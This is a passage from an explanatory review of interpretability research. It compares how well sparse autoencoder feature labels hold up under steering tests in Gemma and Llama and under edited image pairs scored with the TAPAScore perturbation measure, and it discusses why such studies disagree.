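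The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because they never steered with the features one at a time. The link to success depends on the ranks, which they had just found to be unreliable in their own tests. They also steered with the probe's direction, and the success rates don't suggest that it is generally a good direction to steer in.

| Success rate, % | No steering | Probe direction | Difference in means, no SAE | Sets of SAE features |
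|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supplied passage | 41 | 42 | 60 | 58–60 |
| Gemma, positive text | 39 | 45 | 42 | 44–50 |
| Gemma, non-toxic text | 63 | 63 | 71 | 71–74 |
| Llama, supplied passage | 38 | 65 | 64 | 68–70 |
| Llama, positive text | 38 | 48 | 45 | 45–66 |
| Llama, non-toxic text | 63 | 71 | 68 | 72–81 |

Steering with the probe worked slightly better than steering with the difference in means in Llama, but it had almost no effect on two of the three tasks in Gemma. A direction can therefore match the probe exactly and still steer poorly, and a feature that resembles the probe may steer well for some other reason.

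Liu and colleagues propose a practical method that doesn't use the probe. For each high-ranked feature, it adds others with similar decoder directions, weighted by similarity. This raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons on these two models, by less than 2 percentage points in 19 of them. Adding random features instead gave lower scores, so the similarity seems to matter. The gain fits Haque and colleagues' explanation for their failures, that a concept's features work together and pushing only one has little effect.

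### Changing one attribute in an image

None of these tests checks whether a feature responds to the right thing in the input. Klotz and colleagues tested this with pairs of images that differ in one attribute, which they made with an image-editing model. For 2,933 pairs, the model changed, for example, a bird's breast pattern from solid to spotted while keeping the same bird, pose and background. For another 2,534 pairs, it removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella, from an everyday scene.

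They had already matched a feature or a small group of features to each attribute on the original photographs. Let $A$ be 1 if any feature in the group fires on an image and 0 if none does. Each edit of a bird adds one attribute and removes another, and the response of each group is its value after the edit minus its value before:

$$\delta_{\text{add}} = A_{\text{add}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{add}}^{\text{before}}, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = A_{\text{rem}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{rem}}^{\text{before}}$$

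The perturbation score, which they call TAPAScore, is the average of the first minus the average of the second:

$$T = \overline{\delta_{\text{add}}} - \overline{\delta_{\text{rem}}}$$

Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" group starts firing in 40 and stops in 5, while the "solid" group starts in 10 and stops in 30. The averages are 0.35 and −0.20, so the score is 0.55. The maximum score is 2, or 1 for the everyday scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

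The score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, as it should. The researchers also checked the groups for attributes that an edit had not changed. On average, these groups switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for everyday scenes. The researchers consider these rates low, but the groups should not have responded at all, and did so because of either imprecise features or imperfect edits. When the researchers rechecked a sample of the bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter, they rejected about 11 per cent.

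### When better matching means worse responses

Matching and perturbation scores diverged as the SAEs grew. Using CLIP activations, TopK SAEs matched bird attributes increasingly well up to 2,048 features, even after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained SAE's score, but the perturbation score peaked early and then dropped sharply. On everyday scenes, matching rose and levelled off for all four SAE designs, while the perturbation score eventually fell for three of them.

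The pattern had exceptions. For birds, the perturbation scores of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs closely followed their matching scores. With activations from DINOv2, another image model, the declines were milder, and the Matryoshka score for birds kept improving with SAE size. Across all the SAEs tested with CLIP, matching scores correlated positively with perturbation scores on the bird images. On everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features chosen by F1. The researchers recommend SAEs of moderate size.

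One of their examples shows how a match can fail the test. In an SAE with 2,048 features, the best match for "sports ball" by F1 was most active on four images of tennis, one of which had no visible ball. If an edit removed the ball from a tennis photograph, a feature for tennis would keep firing. A larger SAE has more such features to choose from, and any that happen to track the annotation will score well on F1 on the original photographs. It also has narrower features, which might fail to respond to a correct edit because the edited bird isn't quite the kind they detect.

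The researchers also trained a logistic probe for each attribute as an upper bound. On bird attributes with CLIP activations, every SAE scored well below the probes on matching, so the activations contain much more information about the attributes than the matched features pick up. However, a probe can learn the tennis court as easily as a feature can, so its higher matching score doesn't show that it follows the attribute more faithfully.

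### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. In the study by Jørgensen and Hansen, a feature passes if the answer is about the tag, while in the antibody study it passes if the model writes one particular gene more often. Mentioning a topic somewhere in an answer is probably easier.

The kind of feature may matter more. Wu and colleagues used labelled data to choose features by their highest value in a passage, so a feature needed to fire on only one token to count. That rule can select features like the one for "primary", which recognise a word and have little effect on later text. Jørgensen and Hansen required a feature to fire on a substantial share of a post. A feature that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball is more likely to represent the current topic, which also affects what the model writes next. The antibody results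 fit this explanation, since the features that fired at one position failed and those that fired along the whole sequence succeeded. No study has tested it directly by changing only the pooling rule.

Arad and colleagues report that output scores are near zero in the first half of the model and rise in the last third. Of Gemma's 42 layers, layer 32 is in the last third, but layer 17, the source of some of Jørgensen and Hansen's clearest examples, is in the first half. The output score may miss features that shift the subject of a whole answer, because it is based only on the next token after a neutral opening.

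### What a failed intervention means for a label

When steering fails, the label may still be right about when the feature fires, as with the "primary" feature, which is an accurate detector but doesn't steer. Steering can also fail because the strength is wrong. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, steering with a feature labelled "training" made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which was on topic but useless as an answer. Other features may also carry the concept and need to change too. A failure is direct evidence only against the claim that this feature, at this layer and these strengths, makes the model produce the concept.

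Forcing a feature far above its usual range shows what its decoder direction can do, but not what the model normally uses the feature for. Removing a feature where it fires naturally is a better test of its normal use, as in the experiment that set the feature for "short" to zero. Successful steering also doesn't show that a feature fires on the concept it promotes. For example, the late feature that promotes "hair" fires on other tokens.

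If a feature doesn't respond to a changed input, that is stronger evidence against its label than a failed test that changes the feature, because the label directly describes the input. If an edit removes the ball and the feature keeps firing, "ball" is probably the wrong label. But the feature might have weakened without reaching zero, which a threshold of zero can't detect, or the edit might have left part of the ball behind. If an edit adds the attribute and the feature doesn't start firing, the label may only be too broad.

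Testing the same features in both directions would show which part of a label fails. As a step towards this, Klotz and colleagues suggest changing the features they have already matched and checking whether a classifier's predictions about the attribute also change.
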